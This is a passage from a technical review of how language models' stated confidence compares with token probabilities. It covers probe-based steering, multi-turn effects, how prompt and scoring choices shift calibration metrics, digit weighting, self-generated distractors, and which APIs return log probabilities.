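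Their procedure doesn't support that name. The combined prompt asks for the confidence rating before the solution, and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so written reasoning can't have caused the change. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding that reasoning before the rating improves it.

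Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers can therefore control stated confidence without changing the model's weights. But the steered confidence mostly reproduces the probe's estimate, which a developer with access to the activations could read directly.

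### From a single answer to later turns

Kumaran's experiments and those of Miao and Ungar can explain why stated confidence and token probabilities differ at a given turn, since the two depend on partly separate information inside the model. But the experiments include no new evidence or objections from a user, so they don't predict which way each measure will move after a user's message.

The commitment account fits some of Tran's results better than others. After a correction, Qwen2.5-7B may have been less committed to an answer it had taken from the user, which would explain why stated confidence fell as accuracy rose. But when the user only asked again, 67 of the 81 wrong answers stayed the same, and stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average. If stated confidence measured commitment, it should have stayed about level. Tran didn't compare stated confidence with the model's decisions to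 abstain, so both interpretations remain guesses.

An internal signal of accuracy may also become less reliable after the first turn. Tran's probe ranked first answers well, but its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after one persuasive message. Miao and Ungar's method could fail in the same way if developers fitted it to first answers and used it on later turns, because it would steer the stated confidence towards a much less accurate estimate. MTCal avoids this problem by using separate training targets for each turn.

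The finding that models form their confidence while writing an answer suggests that they could have trouble updating it. These models process text from left to right, so later messages can't change the activations at earlier tokens. If a model stores a confidence value next to its first answer, it has to combine that value with new evidence or form another value when it answers again. Researchers could test this by adding evidence, asking for the model's confidence in its old answer, and comparing the results with and without having it restate that answer first.

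The most direct evidence from later turns goes against the commitment account. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* also tested what happens when a user challenges an answer, and found that models defended low-confidence answers and changed high-confidence ones. If stated confidence measured a lasting commitment, models should have been less likely to change their confident answers. Kumaran's result may therefore apply only while the user adds nothing to the conversation. Researchers could test this by asking for both a confidence rating and a decision to commit or abstain after every message, then checking which better predicts whether the model keeps its answer.

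## How the way of asking and scoring changes the number

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang measured how much the experimenter's choices affect the comparison between stated confidence and token probability. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset pairs. Each reply contained the model's best guess and a stated probability. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness grade fixed, and varied everything else.

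### The text in front of the answer

Their most important variable is the text that comes before the answer when the experimenter measures the answer's sequence likelihood. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra".

- In the bare context, the prompt is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's turn starts with "Canberra".
- In the "Answer:" slot, the prompt is the question alone, and the model's turn starts with "Answer: Canberra".
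- In the "Guess:" slot, the prompt is the full request for a guess and a probability, and the model's turn starts with "Guess: Canberra". The model originally wrote its answer here.

| Mean over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Sequence likelihood, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Sequence likelihood, "Answer:" slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Sequence likelihood, "Guess:" slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

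The average ECE of sequence likelihood is almost the same in the bare context and the "Guess:" slot because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Within a single combination, the gap in ECE between the two kinds of confidence changed by 0.287 on average, compared with a gap of 0.304 in the bare context.

The reason is that the mean likelihood rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot, so the better-calibrated context depends on how often the model is right. The following example uses those two levels, rounded, and an invented stated confidence of 0.85:

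| Accuracy | Error of stated confidence (0.85) | Error of likelihood, bare (0.15) | Error of likelihood, "Guess:" (0.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

At 70% accuracy, stated confidence has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability in the bare context but a higher one in the "Guess:" slot. At 30% accuracy, its ECE is higher in both. In the experiment, the measure with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

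AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a general rise in likelihood can't affect it. Yet sequence likelihood ranked the answers better in the "Guess:" slot in all 20 combinations. The better measure changed from stated confidence to likelihood in 13 of them, and the evidence was statistically clear in 8. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B.

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when added to the plain question. In the series of prompt changes leading to the "Guess:" slot, asking for a probability changed the AUROC by only 0.002, although it raised the average likelihood from 0.663 to 0.732.

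This makes the main result less dramatic. A chat model that receives a bare question may well start with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if the model's confidence in the fact is high. When Kim and Kang used the short-guess instruction as the baseline, the average shift fell to 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, and no change of winner was statistically clear. The large reversals therefore depend heavily on including a prompt that doesn't ask for a short answer.

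Published studies differ in whether they take probability-based and sampling-based scores from prompts that ask for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve comparisons containing fifteen such scores. Nine came from prompts that did not ask for confidence and six from prompts that did.

### Which answer, which tokens and what counts as correct

The other choices usually matter less. The table shows the average change in the gap between stated and token-probability confidence, first in the bare context and then in the "Guess:" slot. The examples are invented.

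| Choice | Example | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer string | The model answers "Sydney", but the experimenter scores the reference answer, "Canberra" | 0.054 / 0.224 | 0.061 / 0.093 |
| Combining tokens | "Qu" has 0.50 and "ito" 0.98, which gives 0.70 as a geometric mean and 0.50 from the first token alone | 0.054 / 0.060 | 0.070 / 0.026 |
| Correctness rule | "The city of Quito" is right if it only has to contain "Quito", but wrong under exact match | 0.181 / 0.005 | 0.033 / 0.027 |
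| ECE estimator | Ten confidence groups or a smooth curve | at most 0.027 / 0.010 | none |

(The correctness rule covers 15 combinations, because almost no TruthfulQA answers match exactly.)

Scoring the reference answer is a mistake because the score then refers to the reference answer, while the correctness label refers to the model's answer. It also inflates token probability's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 in the "Guess:" slot. The reference answer tends to have a high probability when the model gave that answer and a low one when it gave a different answer, so the score uses information from the answer key.

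The answer format matters too. When the models chose a lettered option, ECE changed by at most 0.057 between contexts for four of the five models, and the method with the highest AUROC never changed. This problem probably affects Kumaran and colleagues' experiments with two latitudes less than it affects studies with free-text answers, such as Tran's.

Stated confidence depends on how the answer is worded. On TriviaQA, the models gave the dataset's preferred form of an answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form, although both were correct. Across all the datasets, a correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same confidence. This is a problem for any experiment that shows the model a proposed answer and asks how confident it is.

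### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang recommend that authors report:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- whether the token score and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer
- the full prompt and chat template used for the token score, and where the answer starts
- how the token probabilities are combined
- the correctness rule and the answer format
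- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE
- the ECE estimator and its groups
- paired uncertainty intervals, naming a better measure only where the intervals support it
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied for the model to rate.

Their experiments don't include conversations. Authors who test conversations should also report which earlier answers stay visible and whether the score applies to one fixed answer or to the model's current one.

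Each turn of a conversation changes the scoring context, even if the scoring method stays the same. Sequence likelihood can therefore change for reasons unrelated to evidence, as it did when Tran only asked the model to answer again. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that removing the conversation from the scoring prompt almost restored calibration after an objection, but a lower likelihood alone could have brought confidence closer to the reduced accuracy. AUROC would show whether confidence also became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

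Corrections fitted in one context also failed in the other, where they raised the Brier score by an average of 0.05 to 0.15 compared with corrections fitted in that context. A correction that calibrates token probabilities on first answers may therefore not work on the fifth answer in a conversation.

### Eight numbers for 872 reviews

Most models asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100 use very few of the 101 possible whole numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, from 60 to 98, and gave exactly 95 for more than half of its answers.

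A user who wants reliable answers can reject those with low confidence, but a confidence score with only eight values allows few thresholds. Rejecting 205 sentences gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next possible threshold rejected 345 and gave 98.7%, so reaching 98% meant rejecting another 140.

Such ties can also distort evaluation. The accuracy–rejection curve shows how accuracy on the remaining answers changes as the user rejects more of the least confident ones, and AUARC is the area under this curve. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the user rejects everything.

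Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. The samples for each question all agree, so self-consistency gives all ten answers a score of 1. A token-probability score gives ten different values, and when the answers are ranked from highest to lowest, the wrong ones are third, seventh and tenth.

Here, self-consistency only lets us keep all answers, with 70% accuracy, or reject them all. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from 70% to 100%, although no threshold gives an accuracy between the two. Stepwise interpolation keeps the curve at 70% until the next real threshold.

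| Invented example | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, always 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Token probability, ten values | 0.81 | 0.80 |

With linear interpolation, a score that contains no information beats one that ranks the answers fairly well. The same thing happened with Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets:

| Measure | AUARC, linear (rank) | AUARC, stepwise (rank) |
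|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence for the best two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average stated confidence, four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Probability of the class label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation. It can be slightly too strict, because a user could also reject a random part of a tied group. In the invented example, though, random rejection would leave expected accuracy at 70%, so the stepwise value is right. AUROC, as defined earlier, counts ties as half, so it doesn't have this problem.

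### Weighting the digits

If the model provides token probabilities, the digit weighting introduced earlier for decimal scores can recover finer differences from the same stated number. Merdjanovska and colleagues apply it to two-digit numbers:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the model outputs 95. For the first digit, it gives a probability of 0.8 to 9 and 0.2 to 8. For the second, it gives 0.9 to 5 and 0.1 to 0. The score is 72 + 16 + 4.5 = 92.5. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation because the second digit's probabilities depend on the first.

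Digit weighting makes stated confidence finer but not much more accurate. On SST-2, it raised the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Over the four datasets, AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed (0.235 and 0.234).

When a model uses only a few distinct scores, changes between turns are harder to interpret. For example, if the digit-weighted score over five turns is 91, 92, 94, 96 and 97, and the model reports the nearest of Qwen's eight values, the user sees 90, 90, 95, 95 and 98. Two of the four rises disappear, and the other two look larger than they are. The repeated values also produce ties in Kendall's tau.

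A placebo hint may appear to have no effect when the shift is too small to change the output. Averages can make an effect look more widespread than it is, since a mean shift of 1 point may come from one dialogue in five jumping by 5 points. Digit weighting should help with both problems, but Merdjanovska and colleagues tested it only on single prompts. Asking for five weighted estimates, as Jhang did, also spread the answers out, but it made them much noisier in weak models.

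### Instruction tuning in 30 models

Collapsed scores also help explain why stated confidence and token probability often disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the two Zhang groups already discussed) compared the two in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between that rating and the probability of the chosen option was only 0.135.

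Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a text predictor to follow requests, had these effects:

| Average | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated confidence and token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the two scores | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | 0.000000025 |

The tuned models' stated confidence was clearly less calibrated, but it correlated at least as strongly with token probability. Both scores for these models tended to bunch near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare.

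Some of the difference in ECE may come from the prompts rather than the tuning. The prompts for base models contained two worked examples, with confidence scores of 5 and 6 in one version and 4 and 5 in the other. The tuned models received format instructions and, in one version, a single example score of 2. The researchers' tests show that example scores shift the model's answers. Giving both kinds of model the same examples would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the examples.

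They also put a remark before the question that praised the model, criticised an earlier answer or had nothing to do with the task, such as a story about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three kinds raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability, so irrelevant earlier turns can inflate confidence in a later answer. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B's confidence fell when a user rejected its answer, but here the criticism came before a new question, so the two results don't conflict. Asking the model to base its rating on its internal probabilities did not significantly help.

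### Confidence in rival answers

Naming an answer in the question can raise a model's confidence in that answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate chat, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

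One method has the model propose rival answers, called distractors, and rate its confidence in each one separately. If the ratings for the original answer and the distractors add up to more than 100%, the method divides the original answer's rating by the total. For example, if the model rates three birth years at 60%, 60% and 40%, the total is 160%, and confidence in the first year falls to 37.5%. A separate language model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat each other or are compatible with the original answer. The final score is the average of this result and self-consistency.

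In a test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, total confidence was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong, as suggestibility would predict. Over several models, the full method lowered ECE by an average of 0.099 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA compared with the next best method. (The results include P(True) as well as stated numbers.)

Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test conversations, but the method could help there. If a model gives Quito, Bogotá and La Paz 60% each, normalized confidence in Quito is 33%. A clue that rules out La Paz raises it to 50%, even if the model still states 60% for Quito. But a user who merely names Quito might raise its rating without raising the others. The experimenter would have to name every candidate in the same way to cancel that effect.

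### Which models return token probabilities

Access to token probabilities from OpenAI's models varies by model and setting. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which lists GPT-6 Astra among the available models, warns that parameter support can differ, "particularly for newer reasoning models". One of OpenAI's error messages says that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, the form in which the service returns token probabilities.

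Users have nevertheless obtained token probabilities from some of these models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got probabilities for the written tokens from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per token, but requests to the other three models for two or more alternatives failed. Another user later got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4. The full requests quoted in the thread turn reasoning off, so the probabilities may not describe the answers users get with reasoning on. These tests did not include GPT-6 Astra.

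Output format can also matter. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that both models returned an empty list when the request required a fixed output structure.

Merdjanovska and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude among the services that don't return token probabilities, and they could not get them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service. According to a reply in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Google's OpenAI-compatible interface for Gemini doesn't support token probabilities either. Google's own interface may still support them, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin's 2025 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash included a version that used token probabilities.

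Partial access to token probabilities limits what an experimenter can calculate. Sequence likelihood needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The rescaled version of P(True) also needs the probability of the option the model did not write, and digit weighting needs the probabilities of several digits. To repeat Kim and Kang's main experiment, an experimenter also needs a service that can score an answer they supply, which is straightforward with an open model.

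Without token probabilities, an experimenter can still use stated confidence, with or without reasoning, and self-consistency. Distractors also work with stated numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give some idea of the trade-offs. Cost is relative to asking only for the answer:

| Measure | AUROC | ECE | AUARC, stepwise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.184 | 0.771 | 1.9 |
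| Stated confidence for the best two guesses | 0.710 | 0.131 | 0.775 | 2.6 |
| Average stated confidence, four samples | 0.705 | 0.187 | 0.790 | 7.4 |
| Self-consistency, four samples | 0.579 | 0.266 | 0.703 | 4.0 |

Asking for two guesses gave the best AUROC and calibration with little extra computation. Self-consistency did badly partly because four samples can produce only a few different scores, so these results are weaker evidence about how it would do with the 20 samples that Zhang and colleagues suggest for the guessing games.
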